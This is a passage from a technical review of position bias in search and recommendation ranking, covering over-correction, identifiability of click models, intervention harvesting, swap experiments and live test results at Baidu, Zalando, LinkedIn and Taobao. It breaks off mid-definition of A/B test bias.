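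In tests on random traffic from the app, the chance that a model scored a clicked showing above an unclicked one was 69.7% without position. Three standard methods that use position scored between 69.2% and 69.7%, all slightly below the model without position, and the blend scored 70.8%. The researchers then tested two of the standard methods and the blend on live users:

| Method | Change in click-through rate, shop recommendations | Change in click-through rate, goods recommendations |
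|---|---|---|
| Position handled by a small separate network | −2.99% | Not tested |
| Position and relevance as separate factors | −2.78% | Not tested |
| Blend | +3.43% | +2.69% |

The changes are relative to a model that ignores position, so they suggest that correcting for an overestimated position effect can bring fewer clicks than not correcting at all. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long the tests ran. The two standard methods may also have had other weaknesses. But all the models had the same basic architecture and training data, and only the blend reduced the overestimate, so overestimation is a reasonable explanation for the losses.

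### What over-correction does to a ranking

Demsyn-Jones tested over-correction in a more controlled setting. His simulation gave each document a random relevance between 0 and 1. Each search drew up to ten candidates from one group of documents, and users looked at position *k* with probability 1 ÷ √*k*. In a typical run, the engine ranked results for the first 10,000 searches by a good but imperfect indicator of relevance. It then scored each document from the resulting clicks and used the scores to rank results for 100,000 more searches. He ran each set-up ten times and compared how many clicks the different scoring methods produced.

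Dividing each click by the average click rate of its position overestimates the position effect. Scores calculated this way consistently produced fewer clicks than plain click-through rates or inverse propensity weighting with the correct probabilities. Demsyn-Jones advises that ignoring position may be better than exaggerating its effect.

The error can be very large in this set-up. Users look at first place about 3.2 times as often as at tenth. If the first ranking were perfect, the average relevance would be 0.91 at the top of a ten-item page and 0.09 at the bottom, so the average click rates would differ by a factor of 32. Taking that whole ratio as the position effect would give a click in tenth place ten times the weight it should have relative to a click in first. Because the method in effect compares each document only with others that held the same position, the typical document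 in tenth place gets the same score as the typical one in first, and the new ranking loses most of what the old one got right.

Demsyn-Jones points out that plain click-through rates did well here partly because the first ranking was already good, so carrying over its order did little harm, and partly because most documents appeared in several positions. Raw clicks would have preserved more mistakes if the first ranking had been poor or if each document had stayed in one position. Joachims and colleagues' test of assumed examination curves also showed that a correction could be too steep to be useful, but in Luo and colleagues' simulation, a method that overestimated the position effect still beat raw clicks. Whether over-correction is worse than no correction depends on the size of the error and on how good the old ranking was.

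Demsyn-Jones re-ranked the documents only once. A small example shows what could happen if a system used the same method repeatedly. Suppose two queries are equally common, and each has two items. Users always look at first place and half the time at second place. The items' relevances are 0.12 and 0.10 for the first query, and 0.12 and 0.06 for the second. After each round, the system re-estimates the position effect from the latest average click rates and re-ranks both queries. Each round has so many searches that chance doesn't affect the click rates.

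| Round | Order for the first query | Average click rate, first place | Average click rate, second place | Estimated attention to second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 above 0.10 | 12% | 4% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.10 above 0.12 | 11% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.12 above 0.10 | 12% | 4% | 33% |

In round 1, both queries have the right order. But the system's estimate is that users look at second place only 33% of the time, so it estimates the lower item for the first query at 0.15 and moves it up. In round 2, with the better item in second place, the position estimate improves to 41%. The better item gets an estimate of 0.147 and returns to the top. The second query keeps its order throughout because its items are too far apart. Regularly updating the position estimate doesn't stop the alternation, because the right order always brings the overestimate back.

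However, the alternation produces the evidence needed to stop it. The better item for the first query has a click-through rate of 12% in first place and 6% in second. A system that compared these two rates for the same item would get the true figure of 50% and soon settle on the right order. Lock-in doesn't produce such evidence, because the items never move, so shuffling may be the less durable of the two failures. But shuffling can continue if engineers have set the position effect by hand, or if the system estimates it from averages over different items.

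None of the studies discussed in this section measured how often items changed places after retraining. Luo and colleagues replaced the ranker repeatedly but reported only the quality of the rankings, and Zhao and colleagues reported only clicks in their live tests. Zhao and colleagues also trained all the models in those tests on the same data, updated daily, so no model learned from its own rankings alone. There is direct evidence from one live product that models overestimate the position effect, and some evidence that this reduces clicks. But the claim that similar items then keep displacing one another was derived, and none of these studies documents it in a live product.

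Rankings also change when new items arrive, tastes shift or training involves randomness, so counting rank changes can't show whether an overestimated position effect is the cause. A more specific sign is that an item's corrected click estimate rises when the item moves down the page and falls when it moves up, as in the two-item model with *q* = 0.3. Luck can produce a similar pattern, since an item often moves up after a lucky run of clicks and then returns to its normal rate. To rule this out, engineers would have to move some items at random and compare their estimates before and after the move.

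## What it takes to learn the true position effect

A system can predict clicks accurately and still misjudge the position effect. To learn the effect, it needs clicks on the same item in more than one position, or on items similar enough to treat as the same.

### Two items that never change places

In the shoe shops' log, ad A is always first and has a click-through rate of 8%, while ad B is always second and has a rate of 4.8%. Suppose the engineers know that users look at first place with probability 0.8. For second place they can assume almost any probability, because a different relevance for B makes up the difference:

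| Assumed examination of second place | B's relevance | Predicted rate for A | Predicted rate for B | More relevant ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 8% | 4.8% | A |
| 0.48 | 0.10 | 8% | 4.8% | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 8% | 4.8% | B |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 8% | 4.8% | B |

Every row fits the log perfectly, but the rows disagree about which ad is better. If the engineers multiply the examination probability of second place by any number *c*, and divide B's relevance by *c*, the predicted click rate stays the same:

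(*c* × *e*₂) × (*r*B ÷ *c*) = *e*₂ × *r*B

The only limit is that no probability can exceed 1, so the value for second place could be anywhere from 0.048 to 1. Data from more searches would make the 4.8% more precise but would hardly narrow this range.

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the same kind would narrow it to a single value. B's relevance is not identifiable from this log, but it would be if B also appeared in first place in some searches. A click rate of 9.6% there would mean that users look at second place half as often as first, and a rate of 6.4% would mean three quarters as often.

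Even with a log full of such changes, engineers can't determine the overall scale of the examination probabilities, because doubling all of them and halving every relevance gives the same predictions, as long as no probability exceeds 1. The scale doesn't affect the order of the items, so engineers usually just fix the examination probability for first place.

### Linking the positions

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact condition for longer pages. Each position is a point in a graph, and two points are linked if the same item has appeared in both positions for the same query. Clicks can reveal the true relevance, up to a common factor, if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of links joins every point to every other.

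Suppose a page has five places. Some items have moved between first and second place, some between second and third, and some between fourth and fifth, but none between the top three places and the bottom two. Engineers can then learn how attention falls within each group, but not between the groups. They could halve the examination probabilities of the bottom two places, double the relevance of every item shown there, and predict the same clicks. A single item shown in both third and fourth place would rule out this rescaling. Because the model assumes that the position effect is the same for all items, most of them never have to move.

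The condition assumes unlimited clicks. In practice, a link may be based on only a few showings, and errors build up along a chain of links. If each comparison between neighbouring places has a standard error of 5%, the comparison between first and tenth place, nine steps apart, has a standard error of about 15%. Hager and colleagues point out that if a log has too few swaps, a model can be impossible to identify in practice even when the log meets the condition in theory.

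The graph also grows quickly if attention depends on more than position. In an example from Hager and colleagues, five positions, three content types and two device types make 30 combinations, and the links have to connect all of them.

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to connect a graph that is in separate pieces. *Node intervention* moves selected items to create the missing links, while *node merging* assumes that users look at two positions equally often. Both improved ranking in their tests. Merging needs no new data, but it underestimates any difference between the merged positions, so it is safer for neighbouring positions low on the page than for the first two.

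### When similar items can replace the same item

Exact repeats are scarce for unusual queries and new items. Hager and colleagues (2025) show that a two-tower model may not need them if it scores items by their features. Their version of the graph links two positions if the features of the items shown in them overlap. If the graph is connected and the relevance tower is *continuous*, meaning it gives nearly identical items nearly identical scores, the model is approximately identifiable up to one constant. That constant remains free because adding the same amount to every position term and subtracting it from every relevance score doesn't change the model's predictions.

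The proof compares two versions of the model that predict the same clicks. Suppose their terms for position *k* differ by Δₖ. The scores of all items shown there must then differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Now take an item from position *k* and a similar one from position *j*. If neither version's score can change by more than *L* for each unit of distance between the items' features, then

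|Δₖ − Δⱼ| ≤ 2 × *L* × distance between the two items

With a distance of 0.01 and *L* = 1, the two versions can differ on the gap between the positions by at most 0.02, or about 2% in the odds of a click. If *L* is 50, they can differ by up to 1, a factor of 2.7 in the odds. Overlap therefore helps only if the items are close and the model's scores cannot change abruptly.

Both conditions are hard to meet in a large system. Items are less likely to be close to each other if the model uses many features, and deep neural networks can give very different scores to similar items. Hager and colleagues suggest fewer features, shallower networks or stronger regularization when there is no randomized data, but they warn that a simpler model may not reproduce how users click. Their own feature-based models worked without swaps only in simulations whose users behaved exactly as the models assumed.

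Overlapping features can also lead to a single wrong estimate of the position effect. The earlier model that could not tell A from B in effect treated them as one item in two places, so it misjudged the position effect whenever the same ad was always on top. Comparing similar items in different positions can replace swapping the items only if the features capture everything about the items' appeal that the old ranker used to order them.

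### How lock-in hides the error and shuffling exposes it

The graph condition implies that the two failures differ, though this is an inference that neither Chen and colleagues nor Hager and colleagues draw or test.

In the two-item model, B (relevance 0.08) is locked in above A (relevance 0.10), and the system assumes *q* = 0.8 when the true value is 0.5. The logged click rates are 8% for B and 5% for A. Dividing by 0.8, the system estimates A's relevance at 0.0625, so it predicts a click rate of 0.8 × 0.0625 = 5% for A. That prediction is and will remain correct, so the system can't detect its wrong assumption from the log.

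With *q* = 0.3, the items keep changing places, and the log shows that the assumption is wrong. A gets a rate of 5% in slot 2, but it would get 3% if the assumption were correct. As in the earlier example with two queries, comparing an item's rates in both slots gives the true position effect. Lock-in prevents this comparison because the items stop changing places.

The contrast is weaker on a large site. The position-based model assumes one position effect for all queries, so items that move for some queries can reveal the error for the rest. Older records may include swaps from before the order froze. Ads also move when a competitor changes its bid or runs out of budget. Lock-in hides the error completely only if hardly anything moves or if engineers discard the records of those moves.

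The inference fails if the model is misspecified, because swaps can then produce a wrong estimate. Suppose well-known brands lose a quarter of their clicks when they drop to second place, unknown brands lose half, and only well-known brands have changed places. The graph is connected, and the swaps give a precise estimate of 0.75 for second place. This understates the share of clicks that unknown brands lose, so an unknown brand in second place would have to be 1.5 times as relevant as an unknown brand above it to move up. Hager and colleagues advise engineers to check whether prediction errors depend on where the ranker puts items, which can reveal such a mismatch.

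### Ways to obtain swaps

The most direct way to learn the true position effect is to shuffle the top results at random for some users, as Ant Group's shop app did for 1% of its traffic. *How to Measure and Mitigate Position Bias* says this is usually not worth doing, because it shows people worse pages.

Swapping two items at a time disturbs the page less than shuffling all of it. FairPairs swaps neighbours, such as the third and fourth items, while RandPair swaps the first item with one further down. Neighbour swaps change little for the user, but engineers have to multiply a chain of estimates to compare the top of the page with the bottom. RandPair allows a direct comparison, but it makes the page worse for users when it moves an item from far down the page to the top.

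Another option is *Boltzmann exploration*, in which the system picks the item for each place at random but gives higher-scoring items a better chance. Items with similar scores then often swap places, and a much better item rarely loses its place to a poor one.

Engineers can also use existing data in which the same item appeared in different positions. The same guide gives the example of two Netflix rows that recommend the same film, one in third place and the other in first. The user is the same, but the rows have different titles and may be on different parts of the screen, which could also affect clicks. Comparing an item's clicks at different positions across different queries is even less reliable, because its relevance may change with the query.

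Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, obtain swaps from differences between rankers, a method known as *intervention harvesting*. Companies often run several rankers at once in A/B tests, which assign searches to rankers at random, or replace their ranker frequently. If one ranker puts an item first and another puts it second, the log contains a swap that nobody had to arrange. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) sets out the calculation:

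1. For each pair of positions, find the items that one ranker puts in the first position of the pair and another ranker puts in the second.
2. Divide each click on those items by the number of searches handled by rankers that put the item where the user clicked it.
3. Add up the results for each position and divide one total by the other.

Suppose ranker F handles 8,000 searches and ranker G handles 2,000, all for the same query, and the two rankers put items D and E in opposite orders (the figures are invented):

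| Item | Ranker F (8,000 searches) | Ranker G (2,000 searches) |
|---|---|---|
| D | First place, 768 clicks (9.6%) | Second place, 96 clicks (4.8%) |
| E | Second place, 192 clicks (2.4%) | First place, 96 clicks (4.8%) |

Pooling the clicks gives 864 for first place and 288 for second, a ratio of 3. This overestimates the position effect, because ranker F puts the better item on top and handles most of the searches. Harvesting gives each item equal weight in both places:

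- first place: 768 ÷ 8,000 + 96 ÷ 2,000 = 0.144
- second place: 96 ÷ 2,000 + 192 ÷ 8,000 = 0.072

The ratio is 2, so users look at second place half as often as first. If clicks on the two items are independent, the standard error of the ratio is about 8%. The 95% interval for how often users look at second place, relative to first, is then about 43% to 59%. If the engineers used the value at either end, the ranking could still lock in or shuffle items whose relevance is within about 17% of each other.

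The example uses one query for simplicity, but queries don't have to repeat. Engineers can run every ranker on any logged query and see where each would have put the item. But all the rankers must receive the same mix of queries. An A/B test ensures this, but rankers that ran one after another may have served different mixes, for example if one ran before the Christmas season and the next during it.

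Harvesting also depends on how much the rankers disagree. Two rankers trained on the same clicks, with the same underestimate of the position effect, may keep the same items on top. They would then provide few swaps where lock-in is a problem.

In *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018), Fang, Agarwal and Joachims extend the method to position effects that vary with the context of a search. This removes one kind of misspecification, since a single curve for all searches may fit none of them well. They still describe randomized experiments as the most effective way to estimate the position effect.

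### Items that never reach the page

Comparing positions cannot help an item that users never see. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, consider pages that show only the first *k* items. Suppose two items are equally relevant, but one appears in every search and the other in half of them. Ordinary inverse propensity weighting corrects for each item's position but not for how often it appeared, so the second item still gets half as much credit when a ranker is trained on total weighted clicks.

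Their remedy divides each click by the item's average examination probability over all the rankings that the logging policy might show, counting zero for rankings that leave the item out. In their simulations, a ranker trained on clicks on the top five results did as well as one trained on clicks on all results. The method requires every relevant item to have some chance of appearing on the page, so the logging policy needs some randomness if there are more relevant items than places.

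### What swaps cost users

A small swap test can lose very few clicks. Suppose A and B have relevances of 0.10 and 0.08, A is on top, users look at slot 2 half the time, and the system swaps the two in 1% of searches. Each swapped search loses 0.01 clicks on average. After 760,000 searches, A will have appeared in slot 2 about 7,600 times and received about 380 clicks there, enough to estimate how often users look at slot 2 with a standard error of about 5%. The test will have lost about 76 clicks out of roughly 106,000. If the worse item was locked in on top, the swaps would gain clicks instead.

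Swapping two items loses more clicks when they are far apart in the ranking. If users look at first place with probability 0.8 and tenth place with probability 0.08, swapping a first-place item of relevance 0.12 with a tenth-place item of relevance 0.02 loses 0.072 clicks per search, about seven times as many as in the first example.

Besides lost clicks, scheduling and resistance from managers can be obstacles. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) describe the situation at Viator, a website that sells tours and other travel activities. They write that companies often plan live experiments months ahead, and that managers may strongly resist giving up traffic for exploration if the site has little of it.

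### Exploration in ad auctions

Swapping ads also affects what advertisers get for their money. In *Maintaining Equilibria During Exploration in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Wortman, Vorobeychik and colleagues look for a way to explore without giving advertisers a reason to change their bids. An engine could show ads in random order in some searches, but to keep bids stable it would have to not charge for clicks in those searches.

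Under their alternative, *k-swap*, the engine charges for every click. It first ranks the ads by bid and estimated click quality as usual. For each search, it then picks a distance, such as one or two slots, and may swap pairs of ads that far apart, with probabilities set in advance. No ad moves twice in the same search. Sometimes an ad that ranked too low to appear replaces one on the page. Prices stay fixed during the exploration, and advertisers see the new click estimates only when it ends.

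In one of their examples, three advertisers compete for two slots. They value a click at 10, 5 and 2 dollars (the currency is added here), and each bids that amount and pays the next lower bid per click. Every ad has a click rate of 20% in the top slot and 10% in the second. Without swaps, the top advertiser earns (10 − 5) × 0.2 = $1.00 per search. In the second slot it would earn (10 − 2) × 0.1 = $0.80, so it prefers the top.

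Suppose each ad swaps with its neighbour with probability *s*. The top advertiser sometimes drops to second place, so its earnings fall to 1 − 0.5*s* dollars. An advertiser in second place moves up as often as it drops off the page, so its average click rate stays at 10%. The top advertiser therefore has no reason to lower its bid unless *s* exceeds 0.4, so the system can explore a lot in this example.

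The result assumes that advertisers know no more about their click rates than the engine does. If they know much more, the engine can't always remove the incentive to change bids. It can make the possible gain small by swapping less often, but learning then takes longer.

K-swap also doesn't assume that one position effect fits all ads. It measures each ad's click rate in each slot separately, which requires much more data. In the three-advertiser example, if each estimate is based on 1,000 showings, Wortman and colleagues' formula gives 95% confidence that every estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth. With 100,000 showings per estimate, the margin is about 0.5 points. The formula covers the worst case, so typical errors would be smaller.

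Google appears to have used the version with free clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tested Ads In Higher Spots To Adjust CTR For Ad Position* (2008) reports that, according to Nick Fox of Google, the company used to move a lower ad into a higher place in a very small percentage of searches to see how its click rate changed. Google did not charge the advertiser for those clicks. By November 2008, a statistical model had replaced these tests.

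This is a second-hand account of a practice that had already ended, and it gives no details of the model. It shows that the people running a large ad system once thought direct swaps were worth some unpaid clicks. A statistical model can replace the swaps only if ads still change position for other reasons, or if its assumptions about similar ads are sound.

### Using the unexplained part of an item's position

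Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, adapt a method from econometrics that needs no experiment. They published a first version in 2025. It has two stages:

1. A model predicts each item's old position from its features. The *residual* is the actual position minus the predicted one.
2. A ranker learns to predict clicks from the features and a set of extra terms. Each term multiplies a feature's distance from its average by the residual.

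When the system ranks new items, it sets the extra terms to zero.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the residual alone is not enough, because it is computed from the old position and the same features and so adds no independent variation. They rely instead on the old ranker being more erratic for some items, such as new ones or results for rare queries. Statistical tests on three data sets confirmed that the size of the residuals varies with the features.

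The method needs two further assumptions, which those tests do not check. The features must be unrelated to the remaining error in the click model, and also to how that error varies with the residual. Islam and colleagues justify both assumptions on the grounds that the features exist before the system ranks the items, but this timing does not guarantee either one. If the old ranker used a quality signal that the new model lacks, and relied on it more for some items than others, the residuals would contain hidden information about relevance.

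The extra terms have a more basic limit. If the features predict every old position exactly, all the residuals are zero, so the extra terms disappear and the ranker learns from raw clicks. Even if the features predict position only partly, the extra terms leave out the predictable part, so the ranker may still mistake its effect for relevance.

The method still does well in simulation. On the Yahoo data, it reached an nDCG@10 of 0.801, compared with 0.786 for the same type of ranker without a correction and 0.817 for one trained on human labels. Adding random swaps improved the results further. But a version that used only the residual was also competitive, even though Islam and colleagues argue that the residual alone can't remove the bias without further assumptions. Better rankings therefore don't show that the method has separated position from relevance. The method also doesn't produce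 an estimate of the position effect that engineers could compare with a swap test.

### Asking a language model which items are equally relevant

Petrov and colleagues do estimate the position effect itself. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, score the relevance of the products shown in 8,439 Viator searches from 0 to 100. They then compared products that had the same score but stood in different places:

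estimated examination of position *k* = average over scores *s* of (click rate at position *k* for score *s* ÷ click rate at first position for score *s*)

This method uses equal scores in place of swaps, which is valid only if, among products with the same score, position gives no further information about relevance. The language model was too slow for live ranking, so its scores had little direct influence on the positions. But the live ranker may use information about relevance that the language model lacks. Suppose that among products with a score of 80, the ranker puts those with an average relevance of 0.12 first and those with 0.10 second. If users look at second place half as often as first, the method estimates 42% instead of 50%, and so overestimates the position effect.

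Petrov and colleagues checked the assumption by estimating the position effect separately for products with high, medium and low scores. The three curves were nearly identical. This supports the assumption but doesn't rule out an error that affects all three groups equally, as would happen if the live ranker had a similar advantage in each.

Another result from Petrov and colleagues could be evidence of such an advantage. Judged by which products people booked, the language model's order scored 27% below the live ranker's. They attribute this largely to position bias in the bookings, because the gap disappeared when they gave more weight to bookings from low positions. But that weighting counts most the searches where the live ranker had placed the booked product low, so it would make almost any other ranker look better against it.

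The method's results suggest why a simple curve from top to bottom may not suit every page. Viator shows products in a grid, and attention seemed to fall sharply from the first column to the second. In the second row, it rose by about 10% from the third product to the fourth, at the right edge. In the third row, the difference between left and right nearly vanished. A limited swap test on a few positions would be a good check on these estimates. At the time of the paper, Petrov and colleagues had only offline results and were planning live tests.

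### Click models that report their own uncertainty

A system that can't determine the position effect should ideally report a wide range instead of a single number. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) replaces each examination probability and each relevance value with a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. A neural network produces each item's relevance curve from the item's features, so the model can also handle new items.

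They tested the model on 100,000 simulated searches with five results each. With techniques to stabilise training, its curves for the examination probabilities centred on the true values. An ordinary model that estimates a single value for each probability systematically underestimated the probabilities for the top three places.

The width of the curves is harder to trust. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis show that training best meets its goal when every curve shrinks to a single point, even if the data leave several values possible. Stopping training early or rewarding wider curves can prevent this, but the widths then depend partly on those choices. The researchers note that no objective check can tell whether a width is right.

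The model also treats examination and relevance as independent, which causes problems if items never change position. Shoe ad B's logged click rate of 4.8% fits an examination probability of 0.4 with a relevance of 0.12, or 0.8 with 0.06. Independent curves that allow all four values also allow 0.4 with 0.06 and 0.8 with 0.12, which predict click rates of 2.4% and 9.6%. Training would therefore tend to settle on one of the matching pairs and narrow the curves around it, so the output could show confidence in an arbitrary answer. The experiments did not cover a fixed order, because the simulated ranker drew its rankings at random, with better results more likely to come first.

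## How position corrections perform on real logs and in products

Simulations generate clicks from a formula that researchers chose, so they favour corrections built on the same formula. Real users may behave differently, and nobody knows how relevant each result is to them. Researchers therefore compare rankings with expert judgements or count clicks and sales in live tests. In both kinds of test, the gains have been smaller and less consistent than in simulations.

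### Baidu's search logs

The largest public test uses more than 1.2 billion searches that the Chinese search engine Baidu recorded in April 2022. Experts separately rated about 400,000 results for 7,008 queries on a scale from 0 to 4. Zou and colleagues, who released the data, found that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* because the original had several problems. A random order scored higher than every model in the original comparison. The original's inverse propensity weighting used a position effect from a software library instead of one estimated from Baidu's clicks. About a fifth of the logged results were placeholders with no useful content.

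After cleaning the data, the researchers trained on about 1.8 million searches. They estimated the position effect with three forms of intervention harvesting and with expectation-maximization. The four estimates were broadly similar and showed a steep drop in attention near the top of the page, so there was a position effect to correct.

The researchers then trained small neural rankers with and without corrections, averaging five runs of each. The rankers' inputs came from a language model that the researchers had trained on Baidu's clicks. The table gives DCG@10, which is nDCG@10 before dividing by the best possible score, so values can exceed 1.

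| Training method | Raw clicks | With a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (judges each result separately) | 7.55 | 7.44 (inverse propensity weighting), 7.64 (two-tower), 7.66 (expectation-maximization) |
| Listwise (compares the results on a page) | 7.84 | 7.89 (inverse propensity weighting), 7.89 (dual learning algorithm) |
| LambdaRank (focuses on swaps that most affect the score) | 8.23 | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) |

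The best position correction raised the score by 0.11, while switching from pointwise training to LambdaRank raised it by 0.69 without any correction. A random order scored 6.69. BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain, scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks.

Corrections had larger effects when Hager and colleagues used them to train the language model itself. With pointwise training, a two-tower model raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30, which is worse than a random order. With listwise training, both corrections lowered the score, from 8.48 with raw clicks to 7.80 with the dual learning algorithm and 7.45 with inverse propensity weighting. The researchers trained only one model for each method, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

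All the pointwise corrections improved click prediction, even where they didn't improve the ranking. With inputs from Baidu's original language model, the two-tower model reduced the prediction error (the negative log-likelihood) from 0.246 to 0.228, but DCG@10 hardly changed, from 6.111 to 6.114. This is probably because the position tower helps predict clicks in the old layout but the engine discards it when ranking, so click prediction can improve without a better relevance tower.

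### Why the corrections did not help more

One of several explanations Hager and colleagues consider is that users and experts want different things. An expert judges whether a document matches a query, while a user may want something that depends on location, earlier searches or the day's news. A ranker trained on clicks with BM25 scores among its inputs produced worse rankings than BM25 alone, which fits this explanation.

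The models learned from results that had reached the first page, but the test also included expert-rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates, many of them probably much less relevant. A correction that puts two good results in the right order may add little to a score that depends largely on separating good results from bad ones. The queries differed too, as only 12.7% of those in the test appeared in the training data.

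Baidu's ranker may also have been good enough to leave little room for improvement. The models that scored best with the experts tended to agree with Baidu's original order. Hager and colleagues recommend that future data sets include the old ranker's scores, so that researchers can measure whether a new ranker improves on the old one.

The researchers think the position effect was probably identifiable, because four estimates agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the estimates rely on documents that appeared in more than one position, and the researchers suspect that Baidu moved these documents for reasons missing from the log, not at random. Suppose a football page is placed first on match days, when its relevance is 0.12, and second on other days, when its relevance is 0.08. If users look at second place half as often as first, the page is clicked three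 times as often in first place as in second, and harvesting overestimates the position effect. Expectation-maximization would make a similar error if its features didn't include whether it was a match day.

Overestimating the position effect could explain some of the poor results for inverse propensity weighting, but so could the method's high variance or users who don't follow the position-based model. The study is good evidence that engineers can't assume a standard correction will improve a ranking. It is weaker evidence that the corrections misjudged the position effect, because the experts' ratings can't be used to test that directly.

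### Later results on the same data

Organizers of a later competition on Baidu's data also found that the dual learning algorithm beat pointwise training on raw clicks but was only marginally better than listwise training on raw clicks. *RewardRank* (2025) reports a DCG@10 of 8.42, compared with 8.23 for LambdaRank. But it changes the training goal, learning from whether each page received any click, so the gain doesn't show what a position correction contributes. RewardRank's score is also below BM25's 9.54.

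Hager's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, extends the comparison to ten click models, some of which let a click depend on other results or on earlier clicks. Models based on the cascade idea, in which users read down the list and may stop at a good result, ranked results about as well as the listwise methods in the 2024 study. The plain cascade model ranked results best but was near the bottom in predicting clicks.

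These results suggest, but don't prove, that the position-based model was too simple for Baidu's users. A model can rank well by the experts' standard without describing users correctly, and the cascade model's poor click predictions suggest that this happened here. Hager concludes that engineers shouldn't expect simple position corrections to work as ready-made components.

### How offline scores can favour the wrong ranker

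Most teams have no expert ratings, so they test a new ranker on clicks held back from training. Like the training data, those clicks come from the old ranking, so a model that reproduces the old positions will usually predict the clicks well, even if it has learned nothing about which items are better.

In the shoe shops' log, A received 80 clicks in first place and B received 48 in second, although B is more relevant. Suppose engineers score each possible order by adding up the old clicks, counting those on the second ad at 0.63 of their value, as nDCG does. The old order then scores higher, although the new one would bring more clicks:

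| Order | Score on old clicks | Score on correctly weighted clicks | Actual clicks in 1,000 new searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 110 | 176 | 128 |
| B above A | 98 | 183 | 136 |

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the score only if the engineers know the position effect. If they assume that users look at second place with probability 0.6 instead of the correct 0.4, the ranking with A above B again scores higher, by 150 to 143. A team that trains and tests a ranker with the same wrong assumption can therefore get a test result that favors the wrong ranking. Splitting the log by date helps only if some items have changed position, as some of the ads in the Amazon researchers' test probably had.

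### Zalando's live test

*Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* describes a test of a position correction on customers browsing or searching the catalogue of Zalando, a European online fashion shop. The existing ranker had no such correction. The researchers added a small separate branch that received each item's position during training, and the shop set the position input to a default value when ranking. They trained the model on 250 million sessions from 71 million customers.

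Before the live test, they varied a penalty on the branch's weights. A weaker penalty lets position explain more of the clicks. The table shows changes relative to the old ranker, where popularity means the number of interactions that an item had received in the preceding days:

| Ranker | Average popularity of the top six items | Weighted nDCG for the top six |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.001 | −4.34% | +0.16% |
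| Penalty of 0.0001 | −8.66% | −1.43% |
| Penalty of 0.00001 | −14.68% | −2.70% |
| Random order | −48.19% | −27.11% |

As the penalty became weaker, the ranker showed less popular items and its ranking score fell. An increasingly overestimated position effect would produce this pattern. But the score weights clicks by an estimated position effect, so an error in that estimate could also have influenced the choice of penalty. Lower popularity is not an improvement in itself, since a random order (last row) reduces it the most.

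The researchers chose the penalty of 0.001 for an A/B test that split traffic equally and ran for several weeks. The average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%, and that of the top 84 by 2.9%. The number of most popular items that together account for 10% of interactions rose by 3.1%, while the number that account for 90% rose by only 0.5%.

Customer engagement and financial results did not change significantly, but without margins of error, this doesn't rule out a small loss or gain. After the launch, the researchers measured a 2.5% reduction in the overall skew of item popularity. They caution that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous, because customers, traffic and products change from day to day.

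*Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (Celikik, Kurennoy and colleagues, 2024) reports the same 5.7% and 3.1% for Zalando. It describes the 5.7% as better use of the "long tail" (less popular items), although the figure measures the popularity of the top six. The two papers share several authors, so they probably describe the same test and shouldn't count as two independent results.

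Other changes to the platform affected customers much more than the position correction did. Across four A/B tests, new models and richer inputs raised engagement by a combined 15% and net revenue by 2.2%. The rest of the ranker also mattered more on Baidu's logs.

The results show that a correction can spread attention more evenly without visible harm, but not that better items had been ranked below worse ones. If better items had been ranked too low, moving them up should have increased engagement, unless there were too few of them or the quality differences were too small for the test to detect.

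### Recent tests at LinkedIn and Taobao

In *Isotonic Layer*, Cheng and Tao (2026) describe a more flexible correction at LinkedIn. An additive two-tower model shifts the score of every item in a position by the same amount, which doesn't quite fit users who follow the position-based model.

The isotonic layer gives each position its own curve from relevance to click probability:

1. A relevance tower gives the item a score, which the layer limits to between −17 and 8.
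2. The layer divides this range into steps of 0.05, each with a weight that cannot be negative.
3. It adds up the weights of all the steps below the item's score and converts the sum into a click probability.
4. Training adjusts the curves and the relevance tower together. When ranking, the system removes the curves and uses a separate output without them.

The isotonic layer has no negative weights, so a higher relevance score never lowers the predicted chance of a click in the same position. In LinkedIn's live test, this layer brought a significant improvement while dropout on the position input did not, which suggests that the form of the correction can matter.

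Cheng and Tao present it as an advantage that the layer needs no randomized data or separate estimate of examination. Leaving these out simplifies the engineering but doesn't replace the evidence they would provide. With the default settings, each position has 501 weights instead of one, so there are more ways for the layer to attribute the effect of relevance to position. If items rarely change places, many different sets of curves could fit the same clicks.

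*USD* (2025) reports much larger gains from a week-long A/B test on the home page of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where the click-through rate rose by 35.4% in one block of offers and by 14.5% in another. But the new system combined a correction for click bias with a new way of choosing training examples, meant to leave out items that users had probably not considered. The test didn't separate the two changes, so it doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

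Ant Group's earlier test on its shop app better isolates the effect of the correction. Two standard methods did worse than ignoring position, and only the blend that reduced the overestimate did better. Together, these live results suggest that a correction can help, but that whether it does depends on how large its error is and on the product.

### What a short A/B test misses

An A/B test compares two rankers on live users, but it doesn't necessarily separate the feedback loops. Both rankers often train on the combined clicks of all users. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, work at the gaming platform Roblox and define the resulting error as

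bias = effect measured in the test − effect of a full launch

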